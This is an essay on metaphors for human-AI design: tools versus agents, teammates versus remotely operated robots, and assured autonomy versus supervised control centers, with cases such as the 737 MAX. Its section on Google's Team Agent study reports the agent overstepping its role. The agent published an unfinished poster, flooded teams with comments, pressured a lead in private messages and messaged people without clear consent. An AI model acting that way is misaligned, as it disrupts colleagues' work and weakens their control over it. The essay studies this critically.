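Before presenting the idea at a conference in March 2026, Shneiderman put his "just a tool" view of computers to Chirag Shah, a researcher on information seeking. Shah agreed that this describes what the machines are but thought it understated their effects. He replied that a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn or make it unclear who deserves credit for knowledge. He said AI systems do all three because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He liked the word "supertool" and wished he had used it.

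Shah's objection goes further than the drawback Maes had accepted. The car owner in Maes's example never learns to repair an engine, but she knows that she can't. Someone who reads a fluent explanation from a chatbot may think she understands the subject until she has to use it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) explains how the form of the answer contributes to this. A spreadsheet shows its assumptions in formulas, and a search engine returns sources that the user has to compare. A chatbot usually gives a single finished response, which hides the intermediate steps and alternative answers. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues want more tools built for specific tasks.

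Shneiderman's panel does little about this problem, because it gives users control over the request and not over the evidence behind the answer. One of its tone options, "authoritative", could make a weak answer more convincing without making it more accurate. A panel that addressed Shah's concern might instead have checkboxes for showing the sources, giving the best opposing view or asking the user to attempt an answer first. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt. The competition would at least produce the kind of user test that both sides lacked in 1997.

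### Whether a chatbot should say "I"

Shneiderman says his panel would remove the suggestion of a human-like agent. He has objected to computers that refer to themselves as "I" since at least 1993. In the New York Times article *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?*, Hill (2025) reports that Shneiderman first noticed the habit in ChatGPT in 2023, when it answered him with "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." To make clear who was responsible, he wanted it to say instead that GPT-4, the model behind it, "has been designed by OpenAI so that it does not respond to" such requests. When Hill interviewed him in December 2025, he called human-like chatbots "a deceit" and the wish to build them a "zombie idea" that won't die.

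His version has the advantage of showing the user that a company made the rule. It leaves out what was wrong with her request, but a designer could add that without using "I".

In Hill's article, Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, defends the pronoun "I" as the way anything that speaks refers to itself. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have a better model of being human than of being a tool. She also sees a risk in making Claude more tool-like, since tools don't object to bad ideas: "Your spanner's never like, 'This shouldn't be built.'" She wants Claude to be human-like enough to discuss its own limits and explain why it declines a request.

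A tool can refuse a command without having a personality. The self-cleaning oven that Shneiderman approves of stays locked while it is too hot. But the oven's engineers had to foresee only one danger, while a chatbot receives requests that nobody could list in advance. Askell's argument for judgment is therefore strong. It is weaker as an argument for having chatbots say "I", because a chatbot could explain a refusal in impersonal language.

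Removing "I" might also accomplish less than Shneiderman hopes. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people to mark whatever seemed human-like in text from chatbots and other language models, and to rewrite it to seem less human-like. At least one participant saw signs of feelings or opinions in 46% of the examples, social skills in 42% and a sense of self in 38%. If a designer deletes the pronoun from "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?", the claim of empathy and the personal question remain. Cheng and colleagues also found that only five of the 11 earlier papers proposing such changes to a system's text had tested whether they worked.

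"I" is the most frequent signal of this kind. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted it separately because it appeared far more often than other claims to personhood and could obscure behaviours that might matter more. In Hill's article, Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who has studied people's attachment to machines for decades, similarly considers the pronoun a side issue and thinks the trouble is that chatbots perform empathy.

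Shneiderman takes hope from the history of cash machines. In the 1970s some banks gave theirs a human persona to reassure nervous customers. The best known, Tillie the All-Time Teller, had her portrait on many machines but did not last. People wanted their money and did not need a character to provide it. The comparison works well for someone who asks a chatbot to convert a recipe to metric units, but less well for people who enjoy the conversation, and they are valuable customers. Lionel Robert, who studies robots at the University of Michigan, told Hill that a company selling a robot that jokes and smiles will beat one selling a plain robot. He thinks dependence is a problem for users but good for business. If he is right, chatbots could keep saying "I" for commercial reasons even if impersonal ones prove just as useful.

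### Tasks that are too open for a panel

A control panel works well when a designer can list the choices beforehand. People often delegate a long task because they can't list the choices and would rather not try. Maes told Shneiderman in 1997 that designers could not keep adding sliders and buttons. Ryen White, a search researcher whom Shneiderman quotes, thinks agents benefit users by breaking large tasks into smaller ones for them. A panel with a box for every decision would give that work back to the user.

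Suppose a shop owner asks a program to find out why her spring sales fell and what she should do about it. The shop took £130,000 over 13 weeks last spring and £120,000 this spring. Before the program starts, she can choose the report's length and format on an opening panel. An hour later, the program finds that this spring's records show £10,000 for each of 12 weeks and nothing for the remaining week. If the shop was closed that week, she lost about £10,000 in sales. If the till failed to record that week's sales, they probably didn't fall. No designer would have put a box for the missing week on the opening panel, and the owner couldn't have asked for one because she didn't know about the gap.

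The best reply is that the panel can come later, since Shneiderman's proposal already includes further panels that appear as the work develops. The program could show the owner the empty week and let her choose between "shop closed" and "till failed", options she would recognise even though she could never have specified them. If she is busy, it could assume one of them, carry on and record the assumption as a step in the analysis, much as Heer's system records each change to a table. If she later corrected that step, the program would recalculate everything that depends on it.

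The shop owner can also set limits without listing any steps. Kasbah's student gave a lowest price and a deadline, and the program bargained within them. The shop owner could similarly forbid the program to spend money or contact customers without her approval. Kasbah was Maes's example of an agent, but its settings would fit easily on one of Shneiderman's panels.

The reply's weakness is that the program decides which choices to show. If it treats the blank week as a week of zero sales and doesn't mention it, the owner won't know to correct it. Her control then depends on how well the software predicts what she would care about, which is close to what Maes wanted agents to learn. Designers can require the program to always show some things, such as missing data, but if it reports every small assumption, reading them soon takes up the time it was supposed to save.

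An editable record is also of little use once the program has done something its owner can't undo. She can change an assumption in a report, but she can't recall an email to her suppliers. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots can send messages and make purchases, so they need approval before some actions, however good their records are.

How much of this a user needs depends partly on whether she can judge the result. Maes could leave the details to her mechanic because she would soon find out whether the car ran. But the shop owner could read a polished report that attributed the fall in sales to a new competitor and not learn from it that the till had been broken for a week.

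## Teammates and tele-bots

Shneiderman's second pair of metaphors, the teammate and the tele-bot, is about work in which a person and a machine deal with the same problem at the same time, as when rescuers and a drone search a collapsed building. This differs from handing a travel booking over to an agent, which leaves the traveller free to do something else.

### What each term asks of a designer

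If a designer models the rescue drone on a teammate, the drone needs to represent the search's goals so that it can abandon its planned route when a rescuer hears knocking from the basement. It has to predict where the rescuers will go next and fly in a way they can predict. Plans will sometimes clash, so it needs a way to negotiate. For example, it might propose searching the stairwell before its battery runs low, and change its plan if the team leader says no. It also has to communicate, which includes warning people when it is in trouble and not flooding the radio with trivial reports.

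A tele-bot needs an operator who has the training and time to fly it. She needs a detailed view of the scene, perhaps with live video, a thermal image and a map of the rooms the drone has covered. Her controls have to be precise enough to hold the drone beside a crack in a wall. The rescue service also has to name the person who is responsible for the flight, in case the drone knocks masonry onto a survivor.

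A tele-bot is easier to build than a teammate because its builders don't have to write software that models people. They can concentrate on displays and controls and leave the judgment to the operator. But a tele-bot takes up the operator's time. If each of ten drones needs someone's full attention, ten rescuers are looking at screens. Drones that fly a chosen route automatically need less attention, but somebody still has to look at the pictures.

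### Nass's fallacy

Designers start from the teammate metaphor partly because people readily treat machines as partners. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, spent years documenting this tendency. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment with 56 people in which participants who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to see the computer as part of their team.

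Shneiderman accepts results like this one but objects to a conclusion designers drew from them, that they should make robots social or human-like because many people are willing to respond socially to robots. He calls this "Nass's fallacy". The reasoning lacks a comparison with other designs. A study in which people cooperate politely with a talking robot doesn't show whether they would have finished sooner with a good map and a joystick.

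Designers can use Nass's results without committing the fallacy. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, McCarthy advises them to assume that users will see intelligent machines as teammates whatever the designers intended. He cites work on medication reminders that used rules of etiquette to guide when and how to interrupt the user, which can be done without giving the reminder a face or a name.

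Nass himself later came close to Shneiderman's position. In 2007 he and Victoria Groom, a graduate student, wrote, "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." They based this verdict on a comparison of robots with the requirements for teammates found in research on human teams, not on tests of robots in working teams. By McCarthy's account, they required teammates to share mental models (their understanding of the task and of one another) and a common goal, put the group's needs before their own, see interdependence as good, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other. Groom and Nass thought that robots lacked humanlike mental models and a sense of self.

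Some of these requirements fit machines badly. A drone with no needs of its own has none to put second, so it either meets that requirement trivially or the requirement doesn't apply to it. Shared mental models are a more serious obstacle, but McCarthy sees no reason to think that machines will always lack them.

Groom and Nass also objected to the word "teammate" because it encourages people to treat a robot as they would a human colleague, and people then react badly when the robot disappoints them. A survey of more than 1,100 users of smart technology, described in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, suggests that expectations are high. Users wanted a good teammate to be reliable and predictable, but also to build human-like relationships with them and take on extra work when someone was overloaded.

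The prediction that human teams will reject robots has less support. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) cites studies in which people favoured robots from their own group, and some evidence that they preferred them to humans from another group. But people can like a team member who is bad at the job, so these studies don't refute the complaint about performance.

### Responsibility

Shneiderman supports his preference for tele-bots with three differences between people and computers. One is that computers are not legally or morally responsible for anything. He says this is true in all legal systems and expects it to remain so. He quotes Margaret Boden, a researcher on creativity and AI at the University of Sussex: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents."

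His examples come mostly from flying. Astronauts rejected early designs of the Mercury capsule that had no window, because they wanted to see out if they had to steer the re-entry by hand. Neil Armstrong landed the Lunar Module with a lot of automation, but he was in charge and the module was not his partner. According to Shneiderman, the US Air Force changed its name for drones from unmanned autonomous or aerial vehicles to remotely piloted vehicles to clarify who was responsible. Many of the pilots fly missions in distant countries from a base in Nevada, often with deadly results. They suffer psychological trauma similar to that of pilots who fly over war zones.

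The new name makes clear that the aircraft has a pilot, which the word "unmanned" obscures. But if one person watched twenty aircraft that chose their own routes, calling them "remotely piloted" would make her seem responsible for decisions she had no chance to make. Canada goes beyond renaming by requiring people to show a wide range of knowledge before they can get a licence to operate a remotely piloted aircraft.

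The da Vinci surgical system is a clearer case, because the surgeon at the console makes the decisions. Intuitive Surgical, the manufacturer, states that "Robots don't perform surgery." This is accurate, but it also benefits the company by directing attention to the surgeon if an operation goes wrong. A surgeon can answer for a badly placed cut but not for an instrument that breaks from a manufacturing fault. Shneiderman acknowledges that companies are legally liable for their products, so a good tele-bot arrangement may have to name more than one responsible party.

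Shneiderman is right that computers can't take responsibility, but that doesn't mean they can't be teammates. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a report by an expert committee for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, replies to him directly that calling a person and an AI system a team doesn't make them equal in responsibility or authority. The committee thinks the human should generally be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons. It points out that the military has long worked with birds and other animals. A search dog can belong to a rescue team even though nobody would hold it legally responsible.

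The word "teammate" could still mislead people. The robot researcher Lionel Robert warns that human-like robots can create false expectations about what a robot is responsible for. People might expect a machine that apologises fluently to explain its mistake to an inquiry, though few would expect that of a dog. A designer who uses the teammate metaphor therefore has to make the chain of responsibility explicit, whereas the word "pilot" already identifies at least one person in it.

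### Distinctive capabilities

Another difference is that computers can do things people can't. Shneiderman lists sophisticated algorithms, huge databases, superhuman sensors, displays that show a lot of information, and powerful effectors (the parts of a machine that act on the world). He thinks the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities and neglect these computer capabilities.

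His example is the rescue robot that sent its operators text messages about what it was "seeing". A human scout with a radio has to describe a room in words because she can't transmit what she sees. The robot could have sent a picture, which would have given the operators more detail more quickly.

This is a good criticism of that robot, but it depends on how many robots there are. Suppose one operator receives ten minutes of video from each of eight robots. She has 80 minutes of video to watch, and she needs to know within seconds if a camera has passed a hand. With a short message such as "possible hand, robot 5", she would know where to look and could judge the video for herself. The rescue robot's designers were wrong to offer text instead of the picture. Sending both would be a combined design in Shneiderman's sense.

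The opposing side also rejects imitation. The National Academies discuss the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida. Military and police personnel, trained dogs and drones all took part in the response. The dogs and drones were part of it because people's work depended on theirs, and they didn't need to search the way a person would or use the same cues.

McCarthy thinks the argument about imitation confuses two ideas, "teammates of humans" and "human teammates". A teammate of humans cooperates with people on a task in which each depends on the others. A human teammate is a machine as capable as a person. The Surfside dogs were teammates of humans, and nobody mistook them for people. Shneiderman's complaint about wasted capabilities applies to designers who want a human teammate. It applies to designers who want a teammate of humans only if the metaphor tends to lead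 them to build a human teammate instead, which is a claim about how designers behave.

McCarthy also reports that critics think supporters of tools favor examples that are too simple, such as digital cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots. A surgeon using the da Vinci robot guides the instruments herself, so she never has to coordinate with a machine that is pursuing part of the task on its own. Her success shows that a tele-bot works well when a skilled operator can give it her full attention, but it shows little about using ten drones in a collapsed building.

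### Human creativity

The remaining difference is that people are "the creative force" in discovery, art and music. As evidence, Shneiderman wrote that scientific papers "are always authored by people", even when the research depends on powerful computers, telescopes or the Large Hadron Collider.

This is no longer true. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper signed by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the transformation only multiplies by a complex number. The complex line through that vector is an invariant subspace, because the transformation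 never moves a point off it. Mathematicians use such subspaces to break a transformation into simpler pieces.

The open question was whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles are still well behaved. Claude's paper shows that it doesn't by constructing a bounded operator (a transformation that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor) whose only closed invariant subspaces are the zero point and the whole space. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version of the proof and ran it through three independent checking programs, all of which it passed.

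The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider fails here because physicists have to interpret the data a collider produces, while the model produced the argument itself. People did what might have been the assistants' work. Go Check Yourself records that Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

An earlier case dates from August 2026, when Anthropic (2026) described a paper by Claude about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. An Anthropic employee set the problem and gave Claude some encouraging prompts, and two of the company's mathematicians validated the result. These contributions were real, but they don't make the staff the creative force behind the proof.

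A byline is weak evidence by itself, because people decide whose name goes on a paper. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits a different result, from November, to a mathematician working "with the help of" Claude. If Anthropic's researchers had put their own names on the December paper, it would not have contradicted Shneiderman's sentence about authorship, but the model's discovery of the argument would still have weakened his premise about creativity.

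The premise about responsibility is unaffected. An author's name on a paper gives credit for the idea and identifies who has to answer for mistakes. Claude can earn the credit and make some of the revisions. Anthropic notes that Claude revised its August paper to make the proof clearer. But Claude can't pay damages or lose a job. If the December paper had contained a serious error, readers would have expected the company that posted it and the researchers who had confirmed it to answer for the error. Responsibility depends on laws and institutions, so greater mathematical ability wouldn't change this, just as proving a theorem wouldn't enable a twelve-year-old to sign a binding contract.

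Shneiderman's discussion of creativity also includes design advice that is sensible whether or not the premise is true. He wants users to be able to repair, personalise and extend their devices, and to send developers feedback that improves the product for everyone.

### Ten requirements for a team player

Long before these results, the psychologist Klein and his colleagues set out ten requirements for a machine to work well in a team, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004). They began with what people need in order to coordinate. Members of a group must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. Klein and colleagues call the agreement a "Basic Compact", which is often unspoken and can exist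 between strangers. For example, drivers on a highway follow the rules so that everyone can travel safely, and a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on her emergency lights to signal that she is no longer predictable.

The table lists the ten challenges and applies each to the rescue drone.

| Challenge | What the machine has to do | The rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Accept the shared goals and its role, and signal when it can't continue | Warns the team before a low battery forces it to land |
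| Adequate models | Keep track of what the others intend and whether they are in difficulty | Detects that a rescuer has stopped moving |
| Predictability | Behave as the others expect, and anticipate what they will do | Keeps to the agreed search pattern |
| Directability | Change its behaviour when people's priorities change | Stays out of the east wing once the leader rules it out |
| Revealing status and intentions | Make its state and next actions obvious | Shows the next three rooms on its route |
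| Interpreting signals | Pick up the others' cues | Waits when a rescuer raises a hand |
| Goal negotiation | Put its goals up for discussion when the situation changes | Offers to skip two rooms so that it can examine a third closely |
| Collaboration | Treat plans as provisional | Changes its route when a stairwell gives way |
| Attention management | Direct people to what matters without swamping them | Sends an alert for a warm body and none for rubble |
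| Cost control | Keep the effort of coordinating low | Doesn't ask for approval at every doorway |

None of this requires a human body, a name or a sense of humour, and human likeness could even make a machine harder to predict. Klein and colleagues point out that people often predict a teammate by imagining what they would do in the teammate's place, and that this usually fails with machines. Operators may be more tempted to try it with a drone that resembles a colleague.

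Several of the requirements resemble Shneiderman's own. A predictable, directable machine that clearly shows its status would come close to passing his three tests. Klein and colleagues also share his worry about software that adapts to its user, because a more adaptable machine can be less predictable. One of their examples is an autopilot that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The pilots may learn of the problem only when the autopilot is reaching its limits, and then have to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to fly. The usual remedy is an alarm set at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late.

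The other requirements exceed what a tele-bot provides. An operator doesn't expect her drone to notice that she is struggling or to negotiate the plan. In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no foreseeable automation could fully enter into a human compact. They imagined that future machines might join teams as a young child or novice can, understanding language literally and with little sense of nuance.

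Shneiderman emphasises how difficult the challenges on the list are, and quotes Klein and colleagues' description of them as "cautionary tales". The National Academies' committee agrees that current systems fall well short, but wants engineers to use the criteria on the list as targets. Both responses can be reasonable. A laboratory can spend ten years on goal negotiation, but a company that has to deliver a rescue drone next spring would do better to give it a good screen and a trained operator. Shneiderman makes much the same distinction between the science goal and the innovation goal.

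An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the National Academies committee doesn't count them as team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities or shared understanding of the task. Several people who each report separately to the same officer are not a team either. To be a teammate, an AI system needs some autonomy, and its work and other people's must depend on each other. The da Vinci is not a teammate by this definition, so the committee and Shneiderman can agree about his favourite example.

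The comparison with working animals is helpful, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. A handler trains with the same dog for a long time and learns its habits, whereas a software update can change a machine's behavior overnight. The same machine may also be excellent at one part of a job and very poor at the next. The committee itself expects human-AI teams to do better than people or machines alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its advice and control it in time.

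Some researchers would drop both metaphors and measure how well people and machines perform together. McCarthy, who finds the teammate metaphor compelling, also likes this approach. He cites a 2019 chemistry study in which people working alone were correct about 66% of the time, machines alone about 72%, and the two together about 76%. The gain over the machines was modest, and the figures don't show whether the chemists would have done better thinking of the software as a tool or as a colleague.

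### An AI "teammate" at work

Until recently, most studies of AI teammates put strangers together for a short task in a laboratory. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, published in September 2026 by Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google, instead followed an agent in real offices. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used the agent, called Team Agent, over five months. It had its own account, and teams could give it access to chats, documents and code as they would a new colleague. It could answer questions and file bug reports on request, but it could also start tasks, schedule meetings and send people private messages on its own initiative.

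The developers had instructed Team Agent to adopt a friendly, social persona so that people would engage with it as a teammate and not merely as a tool. This is a clear example of the effect Shneiderman said the metaphor has on designers. Some of the software's most useful work, such as searching large amounts of chat and documents, needed no personality.

Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, and deliberately included people who liked the agent and people who didn't. One participant called the agent a "lifesaver". It recovered a design document that had got lost in a chat after an engineer sent it a month earlier, and his technical lead then approved the document. It politely moved two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel into a side thread. It also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

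Many of the failures involved coordination. Team Agent treated every file as current, so it flagged differences between old and new versions as errors. One morning a group of developers arrived to find a mass of comments and lost working time dealing with them. The agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It posted a link to an unfinished poster that the poster's author didn't yet want anyone to see. It also treated a productive debate between colleagues as a conflict and suggested a meeting.

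In terms of the ten challenges, the agent modeled people's intentions poorly, managed their attention badly, and made coordination take more effort. Less obviously, people stopped responding to requests for help in the chat once the agent had reacted, because they assumed someone was dealing with the problem. One participant compared this to the bystander effect, in which people who witness an emergency leave it to others to act.

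Participants disagreed about Team Agent's friendly persona. When an engineering lead told the agent to "stop talking" in a team channel, it sent him a private message asking him, "as a team member", to raise such things in private. The lead was impressed, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. Another team gave its agent a name and female pronouns. Other participants disliked the emojis and the praise, and several were shocked when the agent privately criticised someone's tone. Some felt watched and moved sensitive conversations to places the agent couldn't read.

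Nobody was quite sure who was in charge of the agent. One participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. When it made a series of wrong edits, the software offered no easy way to isolate and reverse them. A control in the settings also doesn't help users who don't know about it. The developers had required consent before the agent could send private messages, but one person who received them couldn't remember anyone on the team giving it.

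Qadri and colleagues reject both of Shneiderman's alternatives. They think calling Team Agent a "tool" leaves out the initiative it took and the social pressure it exerted, while calling it a "teammate" confuses accountability by suggesting that the software has something at stake. They propose treating such agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor", with separate permissions, clear lines of responsibility and records that people can check.

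The study supports Shneiderman's position more than the case for human-like teammates. The persona raised expectations that the software couldn't meet, much as Groom and Nass had predicted, and it made responsibility harder to see. But the study gives less support to his preferred alternative. A version with no emojis and no name would still have mistaken old drafts for errors, and a purely operator-controlled version would probably not have found the obscure bug. The results fit Klein and colleagues' account best, since how much the agent helped or disrupted the work depended on how well it coordinated.

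The evidence is also limited. It comes from interviews with 17 people at one company that was keen on AI, and four of them had used the agent for only a week. The authors include Team Agent's developers, although a separate group of researchers designed the study and analysed the interviews. The study didn't compare Team Agent with a tool that offered the same functions only on request, so it can't show which would have saved more time.

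Several teams settled on something between a teammate and a tele-bot. One treated the agent like a new employee and kept it to low-stakes tasks in the team's internal chats, where people could correct its mistakes. A participant from another team suggested that people should first get used to giving an agent explicit instructions, and let it act on its own initiative only once they trusted it. Under this plan, people would start by directing the agent much as an operator directs a tele-bot, then decide task by task how much control to give up.

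## Assured autonomy and control centers

People need some reason to trust a machine before they let it act by itself. Shneiderman's third pair of metaphors, assured autonomy and control centers, describes two ways to provide one. Assured autonomy means establishing, before the machine is used, that it will stay within certain limits. A control center lets people detect and correct what the machine does while it is running.

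Suppose a port wants driverless trucks to carry containers from the quay to the storage yard. Engineers who aim for assured autonomy would specify the roads, weather and loads the trucks can handle, then gather evidence before the trucks enter service that they always stop for a person in their path under those conditions. Engineers who start from the control center would give an operator a live map of the yard and let her redirect or stop any truck. Assurance is difficult because nobody can list every situation in advance. With a control center, the operator can respond to unexpected situations, but only if she notices them in time.

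*Assured Autonomy and Control Centers* (2022), the abstract of a chapter in Shneiderman's book, connects this pair of metaphors to his two goals for AI research. The science goal leads to products that run with no human intervention, while the innovation goal leads to "supervised autonomy". A combined design uses advanced algorithms for the automated work and an interface for people to oversee it. Shneiderman says many NASA, military, industrial and air traffic control centers already work this way, and that their operators have a clear idea of what the machines will do next.

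### What "autonomy" means

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, has twice tried to define autonomy. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defines an autonomous system as one that can independently develop different courses of action and choose among them to achieve goals, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. A system that follows fixed rules without deviating is only automated. By this definition, a port truck that drives the same loop all day and brakes for obstacles is automated, while one that works out a new route when a crane blocks the road has some autonomy. The Board adds that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

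Four years earlier, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had warned that the word "autonomy" makes journalists and some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action. The Board countered that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level" and that designers build limits into the software.

That reply fits Shneiderman's view, but "at some level" is broad. It includes an officer who chooses the mission for a drone's ten-hour flight and then stops watching. That supervision doesn't help if the drone makes a mistake in the seventh hour. The Board's practical conclusion also differed from Shneiderman's. In both reports it wanted the US military to use more autonomy, and in 2012 it worried that misunderstandings were slowing this down. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping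 Point"* that the 2016 study did not examine catastrophic failures in any depth.

In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board wanted designers to make a system trustworthy before use. It also wanted them to let people check during use whether the system was still working reliably within its competence, and intervene if it wasn't.

### How engineers assure a system

The three main methods of assurance are proof, testing and built-in limits. For a proof, engineers write a mathematical model of the system and show that no sequence of events in the model leads to a forbidden state. The port's engineers might prove that the traffic software never gives two trucks permission to enter the same junction. The proof covers every possible sequence, which no set of tests could do, but its reliability depends on how accurately the model describes the real system. If a truck's position sensor is wrong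 by ten metres, the truck may enter a junction without permission.

Testing uses the real truck, so it can reveal a bad sensor, but rare failures take a long time to rule out. Suppose trucks have a constant chance p per hour of a serious failure. The chance that they run for n hours without one is about e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the engineers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%, so pn must be about 3. Showing that the trucks fail less than once in a million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. One truck driving day and night would need more than 340 years. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in about four months, provided that those months resembled normal use and nobody made a significant change to the software.

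A built-in limit reduces how much the engineers have to prove or test. For example, a simple device, separate from the navigation software, could cut a truck's power whenever a scanner detects something within a few metres of its path. The engineers could then concentrate on assuring that device. The trucks would also stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags, which would cause delays at the port.

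Military systems face opponents who want them to fail, so the Board recommends that independent "red teams" attack a design as an enemy would, starting from the first concept. It also warns that machines that learn will change in ways their original tests don't cover. It suggests giving operators a machine's training history, much like a colleague's service record. This would help an operator guess which situations the machine has encountered, but she would still have to guess how it will behave in a new one.

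### What a control center needs

An operator can correct a machine only if she has situation awareness, which researchers usually divide into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will follow. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulator that supports all three. One person supervises four armed drones that fly planned missions largely by themselves. A map shows targets and dangerous areas, and each drone's symbol changes colour according to its current action. A second screen gives details such as each drone's course and helps the operator plan ahead.

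The simulator shows why a forecast of the next action can be more useful than an exact picture of the present. Each target has a deadline, and an operator who sees that a drone will be late can ask for an extension. The request almost always succeeds if made 15 minutes ahead, but never at the last moment. Forecasts also help when a person and a machine are working toward different goals. According to the Defense Science Board, many automation-related airline accidents in the 1990s happened when the goals of the crew and the automation conflicted. For example, the crew might be trying to continue a landing while the flight computer was acting to abandon it and climb.

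An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. The simulated drones can arm a weapon only when they are directly over a target within a set time window, and they can fire only if they have armed at the correct target. The interlock restricts the operator as well as the machine, so its designers have to be confident that the conditions are right.

Alerts are for problems the operator hasn't noticed. They should identify the machine in trouble early enough for her to act. If a radio mast fails at the port and 50 trucks lose contact, one alert about the mast will help her more than 50 about the trucks.

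The operator also needs an override. In the simulator, a single button cancels the rest of a drone's mission and sends it back to base. This works because flying home is usually safe. A port truck can stop where it is, but an airliner can't, so its designers have to give the crew a safe alternative to switch to. The Defense Science Board notes that people overseeing a system can loosen its limits as well as enforce them. For example, a port operator might let a truck use a closed road for ten minutes because a spill has blocked the usual one.

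Finally, a control center needs an audit trail, a record of what the machine did and why. The Board wants this record to be one that nobody can alter and that people can understand. Accident investigators need it, but it can also help prevent accidents. If the record shows that trucks often brake late on one wet corner, the engineers can correct their assumptions before a truck hits someone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Patriot

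Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Shneiderman has linked these disasters to machine autonomy, but MCAS was automated rather than autonomous by the Defense Science Board's definition, because it followed a fixed rule and made no plans. The crashes are therefore weak evidence of the dangers of letting a machine choose between courses of action.

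The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show problems with both assurance and supervision. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, the automated system that pushed the nose down, used only one at a time, so a single fault could set it off. Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would correct an unwanted movement within seconds. Yet the pilots' manual didn't mention MCAS, and the alert for a disagreement between the sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft. Boeing had told airlines how to respond by the time of the second crash. That crew switched off the motor that MCAS used, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand.

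The Patriot is an American system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery's radar. Some of the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew had only a limited picture of the aircraft nearby, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

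A person was in charge of that decision, so human approval is not enough by itself. The crew needed independent information to check the classification, or more time. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, citing a study of the Patriot, linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire. But these cases don't show that the military should have used less automation. Some missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to work out their paths by hand, and a count of mistaken shots leaves out the attacks the system stopped.

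### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty with supervision in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator usually has to watch for faults and then either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires the manual skill to stabilise the process and an understanding of it to diagnose the fault. Operators lose both through lack of practice, and the automation has taken away the routine work that used to provide it.

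*The ironies of human factors* (2025) sums up the first irony: the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes. A port can't save money by hiring unskilled people to watch the screens, because they wouldn't know what to look for. Its first operators might be former truck drivers who know how a loaded truck handles on a wet slope, but their successors may never have driven one.

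Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, calls a related problem the automation conundrum. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) explains that the more reliable and robust a system becomes, the less aware its operators are of the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Endsley gives several causes in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*. People stop checking equipment they trust. Automation can remove useful feedback, such as the feel of a steering wheel. People also take in less when they watch a task than when they do it. An operator may therefore be slow to notice a problem and then to work out what is happening.

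Better automation can make a system safer even when it makes the operator worse at catching faults. Suppose the port's trucks develop a dangerous fault once every 1,000 hours and the operator catches nine out of ten. One fault gets past her every 10,000 hours. New software reduces the faults to one every 10,000 hours, but the operator, bored and out of practice, catches only half of them. One fault then gets past her every 20,000 hours, half as often as before.

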